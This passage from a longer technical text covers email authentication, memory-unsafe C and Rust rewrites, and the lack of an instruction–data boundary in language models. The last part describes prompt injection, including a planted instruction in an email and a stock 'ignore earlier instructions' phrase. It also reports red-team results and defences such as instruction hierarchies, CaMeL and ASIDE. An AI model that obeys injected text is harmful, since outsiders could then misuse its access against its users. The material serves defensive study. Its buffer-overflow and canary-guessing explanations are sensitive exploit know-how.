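Before these rules, authenticating its newsletters brought a company only a modest benefit, which depended on how many receivers checked. Under the rules, a company that sent unauthenticated newsletters might lose access to billions of inboxes, regardless of what other senders did. Google and Yahoo had in effect imposed a private version of the partial mandate that Ozment and Schechter recommended. They could do this because almost every large sender has customers who use Gmail or Yahoo, so senders could hardly threaten a boycott.

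Google reported that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages after the change, and that senders sent 265 billion fewer in 2024. EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC services, found that the share of 1.8 million leading email domains with a DMARC policy rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in 2025. In 2015, Durumeric and colleagues found policies on only 1.1 per cent of the popular domains with mail servers that they studied. Both Google and EasyDMARC have an interest in good results. DMARC was already spreading before 2024, but such a large rise in two years would be surprising without the rules.

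Google and Yahoo's rules were easier to satisfy than these figures suggest, because a policy of "none" was enough. In 2025 only about 8 per cent of the domains in EasyDMARC's sample had a policy telling other servers to reject forgeries. Many companies had done enough to get their own mail delivered, but not enough to protect other people from criminals using their name. The stricter policy risks blocking a company's own legitimate mail.

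Small senders also had work to do, because Google requires even those below the threshold to use SPF or DKIM and an encrypted connection. A small business whose email provider handles all its mail may only have to change a few settings. One that uses separate services for invoices, bookings and newsletters has to configure each of them, and a mistake can send real invoices to the spam folder. A sole trader who sent newsletters from a gmail.com address through a mailing company had to buy a domain, because the mailing company cannot authenticate messages as coming from Gmail. Google's figures do not show how many of the 265 billion missing messages were legitimate.

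Letting a few companies decide whose mail gets through is also risky. Klensin accepts that any server may refuse mail for operational or technical reasons, but warns that sites that overuse this right will threaten the near-universal reach that makes email valuable.

### How much fraud authentication can prevent

The forged invoice is an example of *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints about this crime in 2025, with reported losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

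Sender authentication could have prevented only some of these losses. It works when the criminal forges the exact domain of a real company, the company has a policy asking for such messages to be quarantined or rejected, and the victim's server enforces that policy. It fails if the criminal has broken into Alice's real account, because messages sent from it pass every check. It also fails against lookalike domains and misleading display names. The FBI's definition also includes fraud through hijacked phone numbers and virtual meetings, which email security cannot stop. Since the FBI gives a single total for all these methods, $3.05 billion is an upper limit on the losses that better authentication could have prevented, and the actual amount is probably much lower.

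Reported losses were about $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, so they have not clearly declined since the large providers introduced their rules. This is weak evidence against authentication, because the rules were aimed at bulk mail and losses might have been higher without them. But a criminal needs only one convincing message to steal a large payment, and if supplier.example is well protected, the criminal can register a similar name for a few dollars.

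## Replacing C and other memory-unsafe code

C has stayed in use for over fifty years, mainly because there is so much of it to rewrite. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and phones, has about 40 million lines, nearly all in C. Engineers have made progress on this problem only recently. Google has greatly reduced memory-safety flaws in Android by writing new code in safer languages while leaving most of the old code in place. In 2026, AI also made rewriting much cheaper, at least for programs with thorough tests.

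### How a buffer overflow works

This C function reads a name and prints a greeting:

```c
void greet(void) {
    char name[8];
    gets(name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

When another part of the program calls `greet`, the computer stores a *return address*, the place in the program where it should continue afterwards. It keeps this address in an area of memory called the stack, where it also reserves eight bytes for `name`. In a simple layout on a 64-bit computer, the eight bytes after `name` hold bookkeeping data, and the eight after those hold the return address.

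The function `gets` copies the user's input into `name` until the line ends. "Ann" takes up four bytes, including a zero that marks the end, which fits. But if the user types 24 characters, the first eight fill `name`, the next eight overwrite the bookkeeping data and the last eight replace the return address. When `greet` finishes, the computer jumps to the location those last eight characters represent. An attacker can run their own code by adding machine instructions to the end of the input and making the false address point to them.

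C allows this because its arrays do not store their length. `gets` receives only the address of the first byte of `name`, so it cannot check whether the input fits in the eight bytes available. C also lets a program do arithmetic on a *pointer*, a variable that holds a memory address, and write to the resulting address even if it lies outside the original array.

Programmers must also free memory by hand. Suppose a program frees the memory that held Alice's record but keeps a pointer to it. The program may then store Bob's record in the same place, so a change meant for Alice's record, made through the old pointer, will alter Bob's. This mistake is called a *use-after-free*, and attackers can often exploit it to take over a program as well.

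### The Morris worm

Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) traces the first report of a memory-safety vulnerability to Anderson's 1972 study for the Air Force. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that exploited such a vulnerability to spread across the internet.

The worm broke into computers by guessing passwords, exploiting the trust between machines running Berkeley's remote-access tools, and sending commands to a mail program whose debugging mode was still switched on. It also attacked `fingerd`, a program that answered queries about a computer's users. `fingerd` used `gets` to read each query into a 512-byte buffer. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra ones replaced the return address with the location of instructions that opened a command line for the worm. Morris had written these instructions for VAX computers, so on Sun's machines the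 same input only crashed `fingerd`.

Programmers could repair `fingerd` by replacing `gets` with a similar function that takes a maximum length. But the first official C standard, published the year after the worm, still included `gets` because existing programs used it, and the standards committee did not remove it until 2011. Even without `gets`, C is not memory-safe, since a programmer can cause the same overflow with an ordinary loop.

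### Retrofits that keep C

Compilers can protect a function's return address with a *stack canary*, a secret random number placed between the function's arrays and that address. An overflow that reaches the address will normally change the canary first. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if it has changed. Developers only have to recompile their code to add canaries. However, a canary does not protect other variables that an overflow reaches first, or stop an attacker who can write directly to a chosen address.

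An attacker may also guess the canary. On 64-bit Linux, a canary has seven unknown bytes, which allows about 72 quadrillion combinations. But some servers handle each connection in a fresh copy of the same process, with the same canary. The attacker can then overwrite only the first unknown byte with a guess and see whether the copy crashes. If it doesn't crash, the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next byte. This takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts.

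As a further defence, operating systems marked the stack as data so that the processor would not run instructions placed there, a protection Multics hardware could provide decades earlier. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code. Operating systems also began to load programs at random addresses, so that attackers would not know where those fragments were. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues defeated this on a 32-bit web server in an average of 216 seconds by trying the possible positions one after another. 64-bit machines have too many positions to try, but a separate flaw that reveals one address can let an attacker work out the rest.

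László Szekeres and colleagues called this contest an "eternal war in memory" in a 2013 survey of attacks and defences. They found that defences rarely came into wide use if they slowed programs by more than about 10 per cent. Researchers had already built a retrofit that gave C nearly complete memory safety by recording the bounds of every pointer and whether its memory was still in use, but it more than doubled programs' running time on average. Software makers therefore adopted faster defences that blocked particular methods of attack, and attackers developed new methods.

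Some newer retrofits slow programs down less. Slashdot's *What Happened After Google Retrofitted Memory Safety Onto Its C++ Codebase?* quotes a Google announcement that the company had added bounds checks to the standard data structures of C++, a language based on C. Google measured an average slowdown of 0.3 per cent. But the checks do not cover code that uses raw pointers, and they do not prevent use-after-free errors.

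CHERI, a design by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts the bounds checks in the processor. Every pointer carries the limits of the memory it may reach, so in the greeting example the processor would stop `gets` at the ninth byte. In 2021 Robert Watson and colleagues adapted about six million lines of C and C++ desktop software to CHERI and had to change only about 0.026 per cent of them. However, CHERI protects only people who buy a new kind of processor. It avoids most of the rewriting but is hard to coordinate, because chip makers have little reason to build such processors until software supports them, and software makers have little reason to add that support until the processors are available.

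Developers can also search for individual mistakes by *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to try to make it fail. Google (2024) credited its free fuzzing service with helping people find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects. But researchers still find flaws in heavily fuzzed programs, and developers keep adding new ones.

### Why old code can stay

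Rust prevents most of these mistakes before a program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of scope. The compiler rejects code that might use the data afterwards. Rust also checks each array access against the array's length, so a program that tries to write a ninth byte into an eight-byte array stops instead of corrupting memory. Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers must put these inside blocks marked `unsafe`, so reviewers know where to look.

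Rewriting all existing C in Rust would be enormously expensive, but Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that it is mostly unnecessary. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If the average vulnerability lasts L years, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/L)

Google observed that vulnerabilities in Android and its Chromium browser project last about 2.5 years on average. Assuming exponential decay, e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent, of them remain after five years, so new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce that ratio to 3.4.

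Suppose a company has added the same amount of C every year for twenty years, and each year's code starts with 100 vulnerabilities. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, 67 per cent of them survive each year. The newest code has 100 vulnerabilities, last year's has 67, code from the year before that has 45, and so on, for a total of about 303.

If the company starts writing all new code in a language that prevents these vulnerabilities, the total falls to 203 after one year, 136 after two and 41 after five, a drop of 86 per cent without rewriting any old code. If it instead rewrites all code at least five years old, it has to replace three-quarters of its code and removes only 41 of the 303 vulnerabilities. It also keeps adding 100 more each year if it still writes new code in C.

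No company can switch overnight, so Google simulated a gradual switch. In the simulation, the code base doubled every six years, and developers took ten years to move new work to safe languages. The number of vulnerabilities still fell sharply, even though there was more unsafe code at the end than at the beginning.

Vulnerabilities do not disappear with age unless somebody looks for them, which weakens this argument. The lifetime data also cover only vulnerabilities that people eventually found. Old code that nobody examines may contain many more, and a better search method could uncover them all at once.

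### What happened in Android

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory-safety flaws made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was 24 per cent, and Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that it had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time.

Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and projected 36 for the whole of 2024, so their share did not fall just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. The drop is close to what Google's simulation suggests, and it happened while most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe.

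Rust cannot explain the whole decline. Before 2023, Google's developers added very little Rust compared with C++, yet the annual number had already dropped to 85 in 2022. Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, made up much of Android's new code, and Google was also adding protections to its old C and C++ code.

Vander Stoep also reported that the Android team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. For C and C++, historical data suggested about 1,000 per million. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in an image decoder, and developers fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, a retrofit built for C, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the flaw anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden zones that make a program crash if it writes there.

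One flaw is very little data, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If flaws occur at random, finding one in five million lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which would still be roughly 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

The age of the code matters more. People have had decades to find vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++, while most of its Rust was only a few years old. If the average line of Rust was one year old and Google's 2.5-year lifetime for vulnerabilities applied, people would have found only about a third of the flaws in the Rust code. The true rate would then be about three times the measured rate, but still far below that of C and C++.

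Google also did not assign tasks to languages at random. Developers may have chosen Rust for simpler, more self-contained projects, and may have reviewed the first Rust code unusually carefully. Attackers and researchers may also know better where to look in C++. These differences make the exact ratio unreliable, but together they are unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand.

About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, roughly 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep thinks they are much safer, partly because an `unsafe` block leaves most of Rust's checks on and attracts extra scrutiny.

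Comparisons between other projects can be biased against Rust. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) warns against simply counting entries in CVE, the public database of software vulnerabilities. Rust developers treat a library as faulty if safe code could make it misuse memory, even if no real program does so. By that standard, almost every C library would be faulty, because a caller can always pass it a bad pointer.

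Vander Stoep also found that Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These benefits gave Google a reason to keep using Rust even apart from security, which helps explain why this repair went faster than DNSSEC or BGPsec.

### Flaws in the replacement

Rust's safety depends on its compiler and standard library, and both contain mistakes. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found with an AI system called Hyenas. Some let a program written entirely in safe Rust corrupt memory, which the language is supposed to make impossible.

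Much of the standard library uses `unsafe` code internally and offers programmers a safe way to call it. Bae found three kinds of faulty assumption in that code: that other code would not *panic* (the way a Rust program stops after an error), that programmers would supply correct components, and that the operating system would behave as expected. A panic can cause harm if, for example, it interrupts a library function that is moving items from one list to another. If both lists then contain the same item, the program may free that item's memory twice.

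Bae had earlier helped build Rudra, a tool that scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library, according to Georgia Tech. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) described a search that included the Rust compiler. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude found several dozen problems. One, which had been in the compiler for more than seven years, let a five-line program in safe Rust read memory after freeing it.

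Faisal notes that Anthropic does not regard these as vulnerabilities in the usual sense, since an attacker would need a program that happened to use the faulty feature. They are also easier to fix than the same flaws in C, because one correction to the Rust compiler or standard library protects every program that developers rebuild with it, whereas each C overflow needs its own correction. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division have run a contest to verify the standard library mathematically, according to the foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

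Rust does much less to prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, replaced its basic file tools with a Rust version called uutils in 2025. Arthur reports in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that an outside audit of uutils led to 44 vulnerability entries in April 2026, none of which Rust's ownership checks had caught.

An article from the Rust consultancy corrode explains one of these flaws. The program deleted a file and then created a new one with the same name. Between the two steps, an attacker could insert a link to a different file, so that a program running with administrator's rights would write to a file the attacker chose. Because of problems like this, Ubuntu kept the old C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files in its next major release. The C tools' developers had learned about many such problems over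 decades of use, and a rewrite can lose that knowledge.

### Whether AI removes the replacement barrier

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a newer language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says that use-after-free errors and memory leaks kept recurring despite constant fuzzing and testing. He estimates that without AI, three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to rewrite it, and says the team would never have done so.

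Sumner first worked with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then traced how long the program needed each piece of data, because Rust requires this information and Zig does not record it. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust, two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. Claude then worked through the compiler errors and failed tests until the whole test suite passed on six platforms.

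The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in a good result. But others can check that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which runs on Bun.

AI reduced the effort so much that a rewrite the team had ruled out became worthwhile. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, drew a general conclusion: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so."

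But Bun was a favourable case. Its tests made more than a million checks, and because the team had written them in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner could also decide on the change himself, and he watched the process closely. Many old C programs have few tests and have lost the people who understood the code.

Despite Bun's tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check. The Rust compiler removes the equivalent check from the finished program, so the step was lost too. In another, Claude copied an old bug that made the Zig program write one place past the end of an array. The Rust version stopped with an error instead, so the bug could no longer corrupt memory.

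The new version is not entirely memory-safe. About 4 per cent of its Rust was in `unsafe` blocks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, criticised the earlier code in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), recalling that Sumner's habit of moving fast when he joined the Zig community had led to mediocre engineering. Sumner says other Zig projects do not have the same bugs, so a more careful team might gain less from switching to Rust.

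Translating C is often harder than these results suggest. Since C arrays don't carry their length, a translator has to work out from the rest of the program how long each one is and which code should free it. C2Rust, an older tool that does not use language models, avoids the problem by turning C pointers into `unsafe` Rust pointers. The result is valid Rust but hardly any safer than the original C. In 2024 DARPA started a programme to translate C automatically into Rust of the quality a skilled programmer would write. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company has since used AI to help rewrite giflib, a small C library for GIF images.

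The Linux kernel is about 75 times as large as Bun was. If the cost of AI rose in proportion, translating the kernel would cost about $12 million, which large technology companies could easily afford. AI has removed much of the expense of writing a replacement, but only part of the work needed to trust it. It would be harder to test the translated kernel on thousands of kinds of hardware and persuade its maintainers to take responsibility for code they had not written.

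AI may have a larger effect on new code, where the Android results suggest most of the benefit lies. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026), Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's main designers, quotes a statement that Meta's engineers had already written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. He attributes Rust's popularity partly to its compiler, which catches mistakes that AI agents make and their tests miss. But if AI also leads people to write much more C, the number of new vulnerabilities could still rise.

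Companies can also use AI to verify old code instead of replacing it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had usually taken experts years. A proof covers only the properties somebody has stated.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

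AI has also made old vulnerabilities much easier to find. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five serious attacks that an unreleased model had developed. One could run an attacker's code in Chrome after a single click, and another could do so on Linux without the user doing anything, even though both programs are among the most closely examined in the world.

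Fixes have not kept up with reports of flaws found using AI. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) covers flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found by using AI to search the kernel. By 11 November the lab had sent 59 reports, and the kernel's maintainers had accepted 38 fixes. The lab had also shown that eight of the flaws would let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The rate was lower for an AI-assisted audit of Rust packages. Maintainers had resolved 33 of the 71 reports sent by 6 August, according to a post on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026).

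Some delay is normal, and neither count shows how long the open reports had been waiting. But the people who search for bugs with AI are already slowing down to help those who have to respond. The auditors of Rust packages reported only problems they could reproduce by running the code. Faisal writes that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, held back a batch of possible Rust compiler bugs until experts could check them, to avoid flooding the maintainers with poor reports.

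This backlog creates a problem for Google's strategy of leaving old code in place. Old code has been relatively safe because its remaining vulnerabilities were rare and hard to find. If defenders use AI to find and fix these vulnerabilities, the average lifetime of a vulnerability will fall and old code will become safer sooner. If attackers find them first, old code could be more dangerous than we would expect from the lifetime data, and companies would have a stronger reason to rewrite it. Even an accepted fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices, and Vander Stoep describes a 90-day patch window as standard in Android's industry.

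## Instructions and data in language models

Premise 4 is that present AI systems lack comparable alignment properties. It is easiest to test on one property, a reliable boundary between the instructions a model should follow and the text it should only read. Standard language models have no such boundary, so someone who writes a web page or an email can sometimes redirect an AI assistant that reads it. This attack is called *prompt injection*. The newest models resist nearly all the attacks in standard tests, but their training cannot guarantee that they will resist the next one. Software around a model can give a guarantee for some tasks, but the assistant then completes fewer of them.

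### How everything becomes one sequence

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to summarise her latest email. It is from Bob, who wants to move Thursday's meeting to three o'clock. At the bottom he has added, as a joke, that AI assistants should end every summary with a line about penguins. The assistant should treat this sentence as part of the email. If it adds a line about penguins, it has followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. This instruction is harmless, but the same assistant may be able to send messages or delete files.

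Before the model runs, the assistant's software joins three pieces of text: the developer's general rules (the *system message*), Alice's request, and Bob's email, which arrives as the output of a tool. The software puts special markers between them and splits the result into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The word "end" gets the same embedding in Bob's email as in the developer's rules.

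In each of the model's layers, a mechanism called *attention* updates a token's numbers by adding a weighted mixture of the numbers for the tokens before it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write this mixture as two sums:

update = Σ (weight × trusted token) + Σ (weight × untrusted token)

Both sums go through the same calculation, with weights that depend on training. No rule sets the weight of Bob's sentence to zero when the model decides what to do. A simple rule like that wouldn't work, because the model has to read the email to summarise it.

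The markers show where text came from, and careful software can stop outsiders from inserting fake ones. But the model processes them as more tokens, and only training gives them any effect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats markers and written warnings as good practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal numbers. They put the same web passages between markers for different roles, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from those numbers. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

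Ye and colleagues next applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with a small open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct markers and 83 per cent with no markers. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, the score was still 85 per cent. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended far more on the text's style than on its source. Such confusion about roles also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2 per cent where the classifier found the least confusion and 70 per cent where it found the most.

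Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no standard model can be perfectly secure. Suppose a detector has to tell from a token's internal numbers whether the token is trusted, and half of the tokens are. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the numbers for trusted and untrusted tokens never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. If TV is 0.98, even the best detector is wrong about 1 per cent of tokens. The initial embeddings must overlap, because both kinds of text use the same words. In later layers, where each token has absorbed some context, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains but do not prove it. Their theorem is therefore weaker than it first appears. They are on firmer ground when they argue that a finite set of training examples cannot guarantee how a model will behave on every possible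 wording.

### Telephones, memory and databases

In the 1960s AT&T's telephone network sent commands to its switches along the same lines as callers' voices. Anybody who played a 2,600 hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers could learn to imitate the new ones. Signalling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s, provided a lasting fix by carrying the commands on a separate channel.

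The security specialist Bruce Schneier compares this to prompt injection in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). He thinks developers cannot separate instructions from data in a language model, because the model is useful precisely because text can change what it does, though he expects that someone will eventually find a way. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), illustrates the same confusion with an actor who slipped a marriage vow into a colleague's script. When the colleague spoke the words, it was unclear whether they were a line in the play or a real promise.

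AT&T could separate the channels because nothing callers say to each other needs to control a switch. Alice, however, might tell her assistant to do whatever Bob's email asks, and then the email should have some control over the assistant. She needs a way to delegate authority, which is harder to specify than a second channel. The second channel didn't fully secure telephones either, because SS7 trusted commands from any connected phone company. In 2017, criminals used this to intercept security codes that German banks had texted to their customers.

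Williams-King and colleagues compare prompt injection to memory corruption, such as a buffer overflow in a C program. They argue that a defender cannot win an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data. As evidence, they report that one simple phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

Prompt injection resembles a buffer overflow more in the arms race that follows than in its cause. A buffer overflow begins with a programmer's mistake, and the processor then carries out the attacker's instructions exactly. Nobody made a comparable mistake in Alice's assistant, and the same injected sentence may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Prompt injection is more like C's lack of memory safety than like any particular overflow, because the design never included a boundary between instructions and data.

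The third comparison is with databases. A badly written website might look up a customer by inserting a visitor's text directly into a command in SQL, the usual language for databases. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can then read or change other people's records. Programmers prevent this attack, called *SQL injection*, with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and the database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it never treats the name as part of the command.

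The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that this repair has no equivalent for language models. David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted helper whom an outsider can talk into misusing its authority. Developers should therefore limit the damage it can do. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.

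This is the most useful of the three comparisons because it shows what the older repair relied on. SQL has a strict grammar, which English lacks, so a database can determine what a command means before it receives the data. The history of SQL injection also gives some support to premise 3. Each website could protect itself without waiting for others, and nobody had to replace SQL. Even so, David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and that better defaults followed only after years of breaches.

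### Training a priority order

The most common fix is to train models to rank their sources. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the system message over the user's messages, and the user's messages over tool outputs. The model was still meant to follow lower-ranked instructions that didn't conflict with higher-ranked ones. For example, an assistant set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to sell a car for a dollar.

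Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as conflicting, so a model trained this way should ignore any instruction it finds there.

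The model's resistance to attacks improved on all the main tests, by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of training. Its general ability hardly changed, but it refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed, and suggested giving each rank of instruction its own embeddings as a future improvement.

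OpenAI's researchers have since made the training much more demanding. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure. It starts with every possible response and goes through the instructions in order, from the system message to the developer, the user and finally the tools. At each step it keeps only the responses that satisfy the new instruction. If none would be left, it skips that instruction. For example, if the developer requires English and the user wants French, the answer is in English.

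Taken literally, this procedure would let Bob add his line about penguins, because a summary can include it and still satisfy Alice. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model ignore all instructions from tools, but then Alice cannot ask her assistant to follow the instructions in an email. Training a model to respect a boundary is hard when nobody has stated exactly where it should be.

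Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that were simple enough for a short program to grade. A second model searched for messages that would make the current version of GPT-5-Mini fail, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for resisting them. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not succeed by refusing everything.

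The retrained model resisted 100 per cent of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed set of attacks against agents, up from 44 per cent for the original model. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on the simple tasks, refining their attempts as they went. For most combinations of model and task, the successful attackers shared a bounty of $510. Participants succeeded on 36.2 per cent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the retrained one. The rate fell to 7.1 per cent when a second copy of the model checked each answer.

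These tests used different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. But a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist people who can keep trying. An automated attacker that learned from its failures against the retrained model also became steadily more successful.

Usefulness fell only a little. Scores in science and mathematics stayed the same or rose slightly. On realistic requests, the share of answers that judges preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

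Other groups are refining the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level ranking, with training that penalises the most serious violations most heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) presents a cheaper way to make training examples, by running short programs that carry out each of two competing instructions.

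### Restricting what the model can do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, leaves the model as it is and changes the software around it. It builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but cannot use any tools. If Alice asked for a summary of Bob's email and wanted a copy sent to Carol, the first model might write:

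```
email = read_latest_email(sender="Bob")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
send_email(to="Carol", text=summary)
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, then runs these lines. Bob's sentence reaches only the second model, so it can put penguins in the summary but cannot add a fourth line that sends the email to somebody else. The interpreter also labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before calling a tool, it can check these labels against a policy, such as one that forbids sending private information to strangers. The theorem by Pant and colleagues does not cover systems like this, because the model that reads the email does not decide which tools to use.

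*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent passes parts of a task to others. It ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it.

All the remaining successful attacks worked because one agent read untrusted text and included it in a request to another agent, whose planning model treated the entire request as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues then required agents to send instructions and data separately, much as SS7 separated control signals from voice in telephone networks, and no attack succeeded. They ran the experiment with the policies switched off, so it tested only whether an attacker could add new actions.

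CaMeL reduced agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks. The first model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it cannot adapt if an email or database entry contains something unexpected. Better models cope more easily, and the loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest. With GPT-4o, an older model, CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for a typical task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

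*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable result for an adapted version of CaMeL on a standard set of office tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the rival SecureClaw system. That system's developers adapted CaMeL for the test, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner has to anticipate every window and pop-up that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that plans for such tasks needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for ordinary office tasks. Their system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

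An attacker could also mislead the model that read the screen and so make the program follow a harmful branch it already contained, much as attackers learned to exploit C programs by reusing the programs' own code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise warns that separating instructions from data does not fully protect an agent in general, because false data can corrupt a task even if the agent never treats it as an instruction.

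### Marking the tokens themselves

The third repair changes how the model represents its input. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the normal embeddings for instruction tokens but rotates those for data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each embedding, which is a list of numbers, into pairs and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "end" in Bob's email would then be represented differently from the same word in the system message, starting at the first layer. Bob cannot undo this, because the software labels emails as data and applies the rotation whatever they contain.

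The rotation adds no parameters, and developers can apply it to an existing model without pretraining it again. Zverev and colleagues added it to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 examples, none of which involved attacks. For comparison, they fine-tuned standard versions of the same models, with markers and a written explanation to show which text was data.

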